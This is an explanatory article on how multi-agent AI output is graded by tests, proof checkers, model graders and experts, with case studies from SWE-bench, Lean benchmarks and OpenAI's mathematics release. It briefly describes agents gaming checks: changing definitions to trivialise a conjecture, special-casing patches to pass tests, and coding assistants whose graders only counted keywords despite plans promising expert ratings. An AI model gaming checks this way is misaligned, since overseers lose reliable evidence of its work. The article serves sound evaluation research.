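# Automatic grading and expert judgement of multi-agent AI output

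## Multi-agent systems, their outputs and the three kinds of grader

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that divide a task and pass work to one another. Each agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search engine or a code editor, and uses the result to choose its next call. Together the agents may produce a research report, a change to a codebase or a mathematical proof, and someone has to check the quality of this output before anyone relies on it. A program can do part of the checking and another language model can do more, but the rest requires a human expert in the field, whose time is scarce.

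### One system, from question to report

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such system, the Research feature of its AI assistant, Claude. When a user asks a question, a lead agent draws up a plan and saves it outside its context window, the text that a model can take in at once. The window holds 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a long search could otherwise push the plan out. The lead agent then creates subagents, typically three to five at a time, and gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the boundaries of its task. The subagents search in parallel, each in its own context window, and send back condensed findings. If the findings leave gaps, the lead agent can create more subagents; otherwise it writes up the results. A separate CitationAgent then uses the report and the source documents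 to work out where each citation belongs.

A handoff is when one agent passes a brief or a finding to another, and details can be lost each time. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) calls the whole design "orchestrator-subagent" and recommends it as the starting point for most uses. In another of the guide's five designs, one agent writes a draft and a second either accepts it or sends it back with comments, so some grading already happens inside the system.

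Anthropic's multi-agent runs used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* reports that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for an equivalent task. On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4, both models from mid-2025, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic does not state how it graded that comparison, so a reader cannot tell how much of the gain would remain under a stricter grader.

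### What there is to grade

The obvious candidate for grading is the final output, which for Research is the report with its citations. Where agents act instead of writing, the final output is the state they leave behind. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a general guide mostly about single agents, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may report a booking at the end, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. The same check works for several agents, because it doesn't depend on how many of them worked on the booking.

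A multi-agent system also produces intermediate results, such as the plan, the briefs and each subagent's findings. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which trains a lead agent and its subagents together, uses the same outside model to grade both the lead agent's final answer and the subagents' reports. The model compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns yes or no, which sets the reward for the whole team. It rates each subagent's report separately, given the original question, the brief and the evidence that the subagent's tools returned. The researchers withhold the final answer and the team's result from the model when it rates a report. That seems right, because a subagent's work may be sound even if the run fails, or sloppy even if it succeeds.

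The trace is the record of what the agents did and said while producing the final output, including every tool call and its result. Comparing it with a fixed list of steps tends to work badly, because two runs on the same question can take different and equally valid routes; one agent might search three sources where another searches ten. Anthropic therefore advises grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took. Traces are still useful for finding out why a run went wrong. *Mimosa Framework* (2026) presents a multi-agent system for scientific research in which a model grades the trace of each finished run on several points, including whether data flowed correctly between the agents, and the system revises its workflow in response. Those grades don't affect whether a task counts as solved. Separate scripts decide that by comparing the output with a known correct result, so a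 workflow can't pass just by adapting to what the grading model scores highly.

### Three kinds of grader

Outputs are usually graded one criterion at a time. A criterion is a single property of an output, such as whether a cited source supports a claim, and different graders can handle different criteria. Anthropic sorts graders into code-based, model-based and human.

A program check is a fixed procedure that returns pass or fail without judgement. It needs an output that a program can run or compare, such as code with a test suite, a number with the correct number, or a proof in a formal language. It gives the same answer every time and needs almost no resources to run. Writing the check takes more work, because somebody has to supply the right answers first. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports on a team that spent months assembling about 40 test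 scenarios with known solutions, and another six months reaching roughly 100.

A model grader is a language model instructed to grade an output, usually against written criteria. It can grade free text, and its instructions may include a reference answer or the evidence that the agents collected. It returns a score or a verdict, often with reasons. Each grading takes at least one model call, which costs more than a program check and far less than a professional's time. The verdict can change from one call to the next, and it depends heavily on the criteria. Anthropic warns that a model told only to check whether an output is good will approve whatever it gets.

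Anthropic's category of human graders includes both crowd workers and specialists. An expert grader is a person qualified in a field who judges an output by that field's standards. Experts can work from the same written criteria as a model, but they can also look things up and object to problems that no criterion covers. Anthropic calls human grading the gold standard, but also slow and expensive, though it gives no prices. In a hypothetical case where a system writes 200 reports a week and an expert needs half an hour for each, reading them all takes 100 hours, the full working week of two and a half people.

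Anthropic therefore recommends program checks wherever possible, model graders where the task needs more flexibility, and people sparingly, to validate the rest. This advice is sensible, but it does not cover how a team can tell whether a model grader is good enough for a particular criterion.

### How Anthropic graded Research

Anthropic began with about 20 queries that represented real usage. This small set was enough because early changes to the system had large effects; a new prompt might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. On 20 queries, that is an increase from 6 passes to 16, which is hard to attribute to luck. A rise from 80% to 85% is only one extra pass, which is indistinguishable from the ordinary variation between runs.

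Research reports are free text and rarely have one correct answer, so Anthropic turned to a model grader with five criteria:

- factual accuracy: whether the claims match the sources
- citation accuracy: whether the cited sources match the claims
- completeness: whether the report covers everything the user asked for
- source quality: whether the agents used primary sources over weaker secondary ones
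- tool efficiency: whether they used the right tools a reasonable number of times

The first four criteria concern the report and its sources, while grading the fifth requires the trace. Anthropic tried using several model graders to score the components separately, but found that a single call with one prompt, which returned scores from 0.0 to 1.0 and a pass or fail, was the most consistent and the closest to human judgement. This single grader worked best on questions with a clear answer, such as which pharmaceutical companies have the three largest research budgets, and it let Anthropic grade hundreds of outputs. Anthropic's later guide to evaluations instead recommends an isolated grader for each dimension. Neither document gives an agreement figure, so a team choosing between them will have to test both approaches on its own outputs.

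People testing the system also noticed that the early agents consistently chose content farms (websites that mass-produce pages to rank high in search results) over authoritative sources that rank lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. This fault is easy to miss when grading one report at a time, because every claim can match its source even when the source is poor. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the agents' prompts, which helped.

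Source quality is also one of the grader's five criteria, but Anthropic does not say whether it was included before the testers reported the problem. If it was, the model grader missed a fault it had been instructed to look for, and people need to check that criterion. If it was added afterwards, the testers supplied a missing criterion, which a model may be able to apply from then on.

### False accepts, false rejects and kappa

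A grader makes a false accept when it passes a bad output and a false reject when it fails a good one. Program checks make both errors too. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark that requires agents to reproduce results exactly, one check falsely rejected the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults in the benchmark and gave the model a less restrictive set-up. The model was working as a single agent, but the same check would also reject a correct answer from a multi-agent system.

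A team counts these errors by having an expert and the automatic grader judge the same outputs independently. The figures below are invented and cover 100 reports from a multi-agent system, each judged only on whether its cited sources support its claims.

| | Expert: good | Expert: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model grader: pass | 74 | 11 | 85 |
| Model grader: fail | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

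The table has 11 false accepts and 6 false rejects. The two graders agree on 74 + 9 = 83 reports. A grader that passed every report without reading it would agree with the expert on 80, only 3 fewer.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. The model grader passes 85% of reports and the expert 80%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would pass a report 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 of the time and both would fail it 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.71. Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was achievable beyond chance:

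kappa = (0.83 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, which is exactly where the grader that passes everything ends up.

Kappa treats the two kinds of error alike. If the 11 and the 6 in the table were swapped, kappa would still be 0.41, though the number of bad reports that the grader passed would fall by almost half. False accepts therefore need to be counted separately, and the choice of denominator matters. Of the 85 reports that the grader passed, 13% are bad, which is the relevant figure for a reader who receives only those reports. The grader passed 55% of the 20 bad reports, which is a better measure of how well it detects the fault.

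The calculation also treats the expert's verdict as the truth, though experts can disagree with one another. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, four experts relabelled a sample of runs without seeing the automatic grader's labels. On one stage of the grading, which involves spotting made-up values in long transcripts, kappa between the automatic grader and the experts' majority vote was 0.707, while agreement among the experts was only 0.398. The study attributes this to individual experts using different thresholds, which a majority vote evens out. If so, a grader that scores poorly against one expert may score much better against the majority vote of four.

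### What teams do in practice

The best available evidence on working practice comes from Pan and colleagues, who interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or in a pilot phase. Asked how they verify outputs, 74% reported human verification, 52% model-based methods such as model graders, and 42% rule-based methods such as syntax checks and domain-specific rules. Respondents could choose more than one method.

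Only 31 people answered the question, so 74% means 23 of them, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 57% to 86%. The paper's abstract says 74% of agents depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but the survey asked which methods gave respondents confidence in their outputs, not which they relied on most. As well as expert judgement, human evaluation included crowdsourced ratings and users checking citations themselves. The study also covers agents of every sort. Four of the 20 interviewed teams used a planning agent that hands requests to specialised agents, which is close to the Research design. The survey is therefore a guide to what teams deploying agents do, but only a loose guide to what multi-agent systems need.

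The interviews reveal more about how teams combine the graders. Every interviewed team that used a model grader also used human review. In a common arrangement described by Pan and colleagues, the model grader scores each final response as the system produces it. Responses that score above a preset threshold go out automatically, and the rest go to a human expert. Experts also check a fixed share of runs, such as 5%, even when the model grader's confidence is high, and developers use the experts' findings to adjust the agents' prompts and settings.

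The threshold in this arrangement is a release rule, which decides which outputs go out without expert review. Sending the others to an expert is escalation, and the random 5% is an audit sample. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 responses fall below the threshold. The experts then review 240 responses, made up of those 200 and 5% of the other 800. Only the audit of those 40 additional responses can reveal a false accept before a user encounters it. The arrangement also relies on a single score for the final response, so reports with good prose but poor sources could clear the threshold every time.

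Even a well-placed threshold is useful only if the model grader can judge the criteria it scores, and it may not be able to judge some of them. A team with a fixed number of expert hours for each batch of outputs therefore has to decide which criteria need an expert and which outputs an expert should review.

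## What tests and proof checkers can settle

The two most developed kinds of program check are software test suites and proof checkers for formal mathematics. Both work the same way however many agents produced the output, as does the database check on a flight booking. Their error rates may still differ between output from a team and output from a single agent, since a team can make different mistakes.

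### How tests grade a code change

A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Large software projects have thousands of these tests, which developers rerun whenever someone changes the code, and the same tests can grade an agent's work.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 coding tasks, does exactly this. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or a request for a feature) in one of 12 open-source projects. A human developer resolved the issue at the time with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and then merge into the main code. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before that change. When the agent has finished, a script applies its patch and runs two groups of tests:

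- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the human developer's solution. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human developer's change. They check whether the patch has broken something that used to work.

The patch counts as correct only if it passes all the fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the change, and all the pass-to-pass tests, which already passed. The first group prevents an agent from scoring full marks by changing nothing, and the second can detect a fix that breaks other functions.

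The tests cover only the cases someone thought of. Suppose a calendar function crashes on 29 February. The fail-to-pass test calls the function with 29 February 2024, and the pass-to-pass tests try a few ordinary dates. A patch that treats 29 February 2024 as a special case passes every test but still crashes on 29 February 2028, which makes it a false accept. A false reject can happen if the human developer's fix also reworded an error message and a test checks the exact wording, because an equally good patch with different wording will fail.

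### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often the tests and the maintainers disagree. It recruited two active maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation tool Sphinx and one of the testing tool pytest. The four reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Five models, each working as a single agent, wrote the pull requests. The oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers used GitHub, as in ordinary code review, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

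Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad. To measure this inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rejected patches were close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to mergeable.

METR divides the maintainers' acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for this. Suppose, roughly in line with METR's averages, that 58 of 100 AI patches pass the tests and a maintainer would merge 23. The raw gap is 35 points. Dividing 23 by 0.68 gives 34, which reduces the gap to 24 points, METR's headline result. METR's summary describes roughly half of the test-passing patches as unfit to merge even after the adjustment, but on these averages the share is nearer 40%.

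The adjustment is rough. With 47 patches, a standard 95% interval around the 68% baseline runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's published margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap in the example would be 15 points with a baseline of 54% and 29 points with a baseline of 80%, so it doesn't disappear anywhere in that range.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the issue or contained bugs, some because they broke other code, and some because they were of poor quality, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Patches with bugs or breakages are clear false accepts, because the tests were meant to catch those faults. The tests did not measure code quality. A linter, a program that checks code against style rules, could check some of it, but a reader still has to judge whether a change suits the project's design.

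The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its patches that passed but did not work properly. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. To check whether fussiness about style explained the maintainers' judgements, METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer put it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, and the result was very similar.

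False rejects were much rarer. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues (3.7%), although with so few issues the true rate could be as high as about 18%. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that would reject valid fixes, so a team's own unscreened tests are likely to reject them more often.

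METR attaches several caveats to the study. The agents had one attempt each and got no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write mergeable code, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every pull request. METR told them the patches had passed a test-based grader and asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study also covers only part of one benchmark and one way of running the agents.

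Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, so the 24-point figure describes models that are now at least a year old. The study gives little basis for extrapolating to newer ones. The maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this difference shrinks and loses statistical significance when METR includes only the best models of their time. The study also doesn't show how a multi-agent system would perform. An agent that reviews other agents' code might catch quality problems before a maintainer sees them, or several agents working on different files might introduce more inconsistencies. With newer models and multi-agent systems, a test suite can still pass both a clean patch and one that a maintainer would send back.

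### How Lean checks a proof

A test tries a function on particular inputs, but a proof has to cover all of them, usually infinitely many. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Here is a small example, the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ)
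    (ha : ∃ k, a = k + k) (hb : ∃ m, b = m + m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = n + n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state that if two natural numbers, a and b, are each some number added to itself, then so is a + b. The rest is the proof, which uses k for half of a and m for half of b, and gives k + m as half of the sum. The command omega, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, then proves that a + b equals (k + m) + (k + m). If an agent had given k alone as half of the sum, omega would have failed and Lean would have reported an error at that line.

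Commands such as omega are called tactics. A tactic produces a proof term, a fully explicit record of the inferences, and a small core program called the kernel checks this record against the rules of the logic. A tactic can therefore be long, complicated and even faulty without putting the result at risk. An agent can search for a proof by any means, including guesswork, because the kernel's check does not depend on how the proof was found.

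The proof checker Lean lets one agent in a multi-agent system state an intermediate result, put the placeholder sorry where the proof should be, and leave the proof to another agent. Lean treats each placeholder as an additional axiom, an assumption accepted without proof, so a program can detect any that remain at the end.

An agent under pressure to pass might try to cheat the checker, however, for instance by changing a definition so that a hard conjecture becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, guard against this in a benchmark of 68 conjectures, all of them open in August 2026, from the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. The agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It works in an isolated environment, and only the text of its proof leaves that environment. Comparator, a program that Lean's developers maintain,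 then compares the submission with a trusted copy of the conjecture. It accepts the submission only if:

- it proves exactly the trusted statement, with every definition that the statement depends on unchanged
- it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, which rules out sorry
- the kernel accepts the whole proof when Comparator runs it again from scratch.

If a proof passes these checks, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless a bug in the kernel, Comparator or its sandbox caused a faulty proof to be accepted.

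Few program checks offer that much. Adamczewski and Bloom describe two other benchmarks of open problems that are limited to answers a computer can test, such as a graph or a formula with certain properties. In HorizonMath, a proposed formula passes if it matches a reference value to high precision, which is strong evidence that the formula is correct but not a proof. The benchmark also needs a model grader to reject answers that merely copy in the reference value. FrontierMath: Open Problems has a custom checking program for each problem, and in July 2026 its organisers removed two problems because their programs would not reliably recognise correct solutions. The check had also been at fault on CORE-Bench.

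### Whether the statement is the right one

Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, which someone had to translate from ordinary mathematical language. The translation can be wrong without triggering an error message. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. Someone who formalises a conjecture about differences using natural numbers instead of integers may later receive a valid proof of a statement they didn't intend. An accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows in the given system, but not that it captures the intended theorem or that the result is new or significant. This distinction is central to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal mathematics with language models.

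Formal statements of Erdős problems have not always matched the intended question. An earlier project ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements and resolved nine of them. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine belong to seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved. Problem 741, for example, asks about the density of a set of numbers. The agent disproved the statement under one definition of density and proved it under another, while the version with a third definition remains open. Lean checked the proofs correctly, but deciding which version answers Erdős's question takes someone who knows the subject.

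FrontierMath Erdős relies on Bloom, a mathematician who runs the website that catalogues the problems, to make sure its formal statements match the original conjectures. For 50 of the 68 conjectures, the benchmark uses statements from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Where the library had several versions, Bloom chose the one that best represented the problem. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom checked each translation against the original.

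This takes little of an expert's time, because each statement needs checking only once. Five models then made one attempt at each conjecture, 340 attempts in all. Comparator could grade every submission without anyone reading it. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, resolved two conjectures within the budget of $300 per attempt, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more. Most attempts produced no valid proof, and no expert had to search them for errors.

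The models could delegate work to subagents, which makes this benchmark closer to a multi-agent setting than METR's study, but the benchmark doesn't show that delegation helped. On a similar benchmark, OEIS Open, agents that could delegate scored no better than a basic agent with minimal tools.

Strict checking can reject valid work. An agent may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, or the argument may depend on standard results that are missing from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and the agent must formalize them first. Mathematicians would also value a proof that one of the conjectures implies a famous open problem, but such a proof earns no credit on the benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. For a team deciding what to publish, these false rejections are tolerable because a rejected proof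 can still go to an expert.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI took a less strict approach on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unnamed internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Unlike FrontierMath Erdős, which reports every failure, OpenAI has not said which problems its model could not solve.

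It is not publicly known whether the system that produced the manuscripts is multi-agent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) attributes the work to "AI agents", but the plural may just mean many separate runs, and OpenAI has not published its prompts. The release is therefore useful evidence about checking proofs, but not about how well agents work together.

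Only a minority of the results came with Lean proofs, so most of the release depended on informal arguments that OpenAI did not fully vouch for. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports the company's warning that some of the unverified results could contain errors. A second Infobae article, citing the repository, says about 42% of the main results had formal proofs. In Information Age (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee of Monash University puts the number at 300, which is 42% of 722. Hindustan Times counts by problem and reports formal proofs for 127 of the 372, or 34%. The difference may come from the unit or from the date of the count, since OpenAI has promised to keep adding formal proofs.

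OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements, clarify assumptions and update a citation. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. That figure is a minimum, not an error rate, because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expects people to find more errors.

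Accounts differ on who found the mistakes. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it discovered them in an internal audit. Infobae, citing Scientific American, reports that the withdrawals came after experts discovered a significant error. Both accounts could be true if outside experts alerted OpenAI or took part in its audit.

Lean catches errors such as a wrong sign that breaks an argument, provided that someone has written the argument in Lean. Townsend said that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Release would then have depended on a program check, and the remaining manuscripts would have waited for a formal proof or an expert. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is also most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. He expects most of them to be correct or repairable,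 and some to contain errors that may be serious.

Some people also doubt the Lean proofs. Lee warns that people and programs sometimes formalise results incorrectly, and mentions past problems with AI-generated formalisations, including the one for OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Peter Woit of Columbia University raises the same doubt in his blog post *Slopocalypse* (2026). An expert can remove much of this doubt by comparing the formal statement and its definitions with the claim in the manuscript. This takes far less work than reading the proof, which runs to more than 100 pages in some of these papers, but doing it for 300 formalised results is still a substantial job.

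Many of the complaints were not about correctness. Lee reports that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some of the texts were AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at did better at citing other people's work. OpenAI itself fairly describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished articles, but this leaves readers to do the polishing.

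People also have to judge whether a result matters, since formal checking doesn't show this. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 of the manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae, he considered only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. This is one expert's opinion on a small part of the release.

A proof checker also returns the same verdict whether or not a paper credits earlier work. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which included a result on the soficity problem, a question about infinite groups. The mathematician Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two recent papers showed human researchers had not reached a stalemate on the problem, yet OpenAI seemed to ignore those papers in its initial press release. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to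 attribute the ideas in the paper itself.

Mathematicians still had work to do on the solutions to FrontierMath Erdős, even though each had been formally verified. To understand the disproof of problem 1, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, Bloom recast the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. For problem 74, about colouring infinite graphs, the formal proof establishes that a certain function exists, but the underlying argument appears to show roughly which function works. Astra disproved that conjecture six separate times. After what they call a superficial examination, Adamczewski and Bloom believe the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments, but they expect to need time to form a proper opinion.

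## What model graders can settle

A model grader can at least try to apply criteria such as readability. Test suites and proof checkers can't, so they could not have detected that some of OpenAI's manuscripts were unreadable. Model graders are much more reliable when an expert has already written the relevant knowledge into the criterion and the model only has to look for it than when the model has to supply that knowledge itself.

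### From prompt to verdict

In its simplest form, a model grader makes one call, with a prompt that contains the task, the agents' output, the criteria and a format for the reply. The verdict takes one of three forms:

- Pass or fail. A release rule can use this directly.
- A score, for example from 1 to 6. This conveys more, but only if the prompt describes what each score means.
- A preference between two outputs. This suits a team comparing two versions of its system, but the preferred output may still be unfit for release.

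Most outputs have to meet many criteria, and a formula then combines the verdicts. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, a benchmark of 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria, give each criterion a weight from −5 to 5. Negative weights mark faults. The verdict is 1 if the report satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it does so partly and 0 if it doesn't:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

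In an invented example, a report fully meets a criterion worth 5, partly meets one worth 3 for half credit, and contains a fault worth −4. Its score is (5 + 1.5 − 4) / (5 + 3), or about 0.31.

### Graders that use tools

A grader that makes a single model call can judge only the text in its prompt. That isn't enough to tell whether a cited page supports a claim, or whether changes across a dozen files are consistent with each other, so some graders are agents themselves.

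Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, use tools to check citations in investment reports. One model extracts the individual claims and their citations. A program fetches each cited page, and a second model compares the claim with the text. If the program can't fetch the page, a model with web search tries to find the source. The system labels each claim as supported, absent from its source or impossible to verify. Without the last label, it would have to guess whenever a page was missing or behind a paywall.

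Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, built a grader that works more freely. It runs on Claude Opus 4.5 and compares two programs meant to evaluate the same AI agent. The grader moves through the directories, reads the plans and code, and looks at traces of the agent at work. It then names a winner or a tie on each of five criteria. This freedom makes the verdicts less repeatable. Three runs on the same material all agreed only 76.3% of the time.

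AI coding assistants wrote the software in that comparison, and it shows the risk of letting a model write the graders. In one case the assistant's plan called for experts to rate outputs from 1 to 5, but its code only checked for keywords. Another evaluation scored travel itineraries by searching for 30 action verbs, so a note that a museum was closed could score as well as a detailed plan for visiting it. Without guidance on how to design evaluations, the assistants relied at least partly on such keyword counts in 35% to 75% of evaluations, depending on the set-up. Guidance reduced the share to 20%. A team that read only the plan would think it had a model grader when it had a poor program check.

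### Splitting a vague criterion

Consider an invented report on battery recycling, which a lead agent wrote from the findings of three subagents. A model grader scores it from 1 to 5 on "good use of sources" and gives it a 4. The report has plenty of citations, and most are to well-known outlets. A more useful set of criteria would ask three questions:

1. Does every figure in the report have a citation?
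2. Does each cited page state the figure that the report takes from it?
3. Does each figure come from the organisation that collected it, and not from a page repeating it?

All 12 figures in the report have citations, so it passes the first criterion. It fails the second because it presents a figure for capacity planned for 2028 as current capacity. It also fails the third because three figures come from a news aggregator. A grader can check the first criterion from the report alone, but needs to open the cited pages to check the other two. The second failure gives the team a reason to look in the trace for whether a subagent misread the page or the lead agent dropped the word "planned" after the handoff, which a score of 4 would not have done.

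These criteria follow the rules that *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) sets for a benchmark in law and finance. Each criterion should test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on, and contain all the information the grader needs. But none of the three criteria would reveal that the report had missed the most important study on the subject. Someone who knows the literature has to notice the omission or name the study in a fourth criterion.

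### Agreement with experts

Akyürek and colleagues built their benchmark by writing expert knowledge into the criteria. They recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and between 10 and 30 criteria for each. In one example, a response loses points if it discusses Section 355 of the US tax code, which is irrelevant to the question. It takes a tax specialist to know this, but a model can easily check whether the response mentions Section 355.

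To test the graders, two experts and three models judged answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 of the tasks, marking each criterion as met or not. Cohen's kappa between model and expert was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It was 0.589 between the two experts. On these answers, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did, so the researchers chose o4-mini, which was cheaper to run.

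Sharma and colleagues tested model graders on longer texts, the reports of three commercial research agents from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. They measured agreement by macro F1. For each possible verdict, F1 combines precision (how often the expert gave that verdict when the grader did) with recall (how often the grader gave it when the expert did):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

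Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. In the invented table of 100 reports used earlier to explain kappa, F1 is 0.90 for "good" and 0.51 for "bad". Macro F1 is therefore 0.71, while kappa is 0.41.

With two grades, met or not met, macro F1 between the models and the human annotators ranged from 0.72 to 0.76. When both graders pass the same share of outputs, kappa equals 2 × macro F1 − 1. This formula also fits the model graders on the law and finance tasks, and it gives a kappa of roughly 0.43 to 0.52 here, clearly lower than in law and finance. The annotators had general backgrounds in science and technology, not specialist knowledge of each question's subject, so agreement with expert graders could differ.

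Adding a third grade, "partially satisfied", lowered macro F1 to between 0.53 and 0.57. Some of this fall is expected, because chance alone gives about 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three. The graders covered a little under half of the distance from chance to perfect agreement with two grades, and about a third with three. The two-grade results also count "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removes any disagreement between those two. The higher two-grade score is still a good reason to use two grades for a release decision, but it doesn't show that the models read more accurately when they have fewer options.

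The wording of the criteria had an even larger effect. Short examples, such as the name of a relevant policy, raised macro F1 by one to three points. When a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria, macro F1 fell by about 20 points, from 0.76 to 0.56 on Google's reports. Sharma and colleagues suspect the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria.

In both benchmarks, people wrote criteria for each question, but a multi-agent system in daily use gets new questions that nobody has written criteria for. The team running it can apply general criteria to every report, as Anthropic did with Research, or have a model write criteria for each question. The benchmarks' agreement figures don't cover either approach.

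Agreement can also vary widely between criteria. Zhou and colleagues had three experts compare 40 pairs of evaluations, one from the researchers' own tool, EvalAgent, and one from a coding assistant without its guidance. The grader's verdict matched the experts' majority at these rates:

| Criterion | Match with experts |
|---|---|
| Relevance of the metrics | 97.5% |
| Meeting the user's requirements | 95.0% |
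| Quality of the code | 72.5% |
| Whether the code follows the plan | 60.0% |
| Quality of the plan | 50.0% |

The researchers attribute the two lowest figures to subjectivity. But the experts agreed almost perfectly with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) of 0.923 across all the judgements. If these two criteria were mainly a matter of taste, the experts should have disagreed too, unless their disagreement was confined to those criteria. The figure was 60% for whether code follows a plan, which sounds like something a model could judge by reading both, so it is risky to guess which criteria are easy to grade. With 40 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%.

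The high figures also need some caution. Experts preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of their judgements, so a grader that always named EvalAgent would have agreed with them about that often, slightly more than the 75% the real grader achieved over all five criteria. Only three of the 20 agents evaluated were multi-agent systems, too few to show whether the grader performs worse on them.

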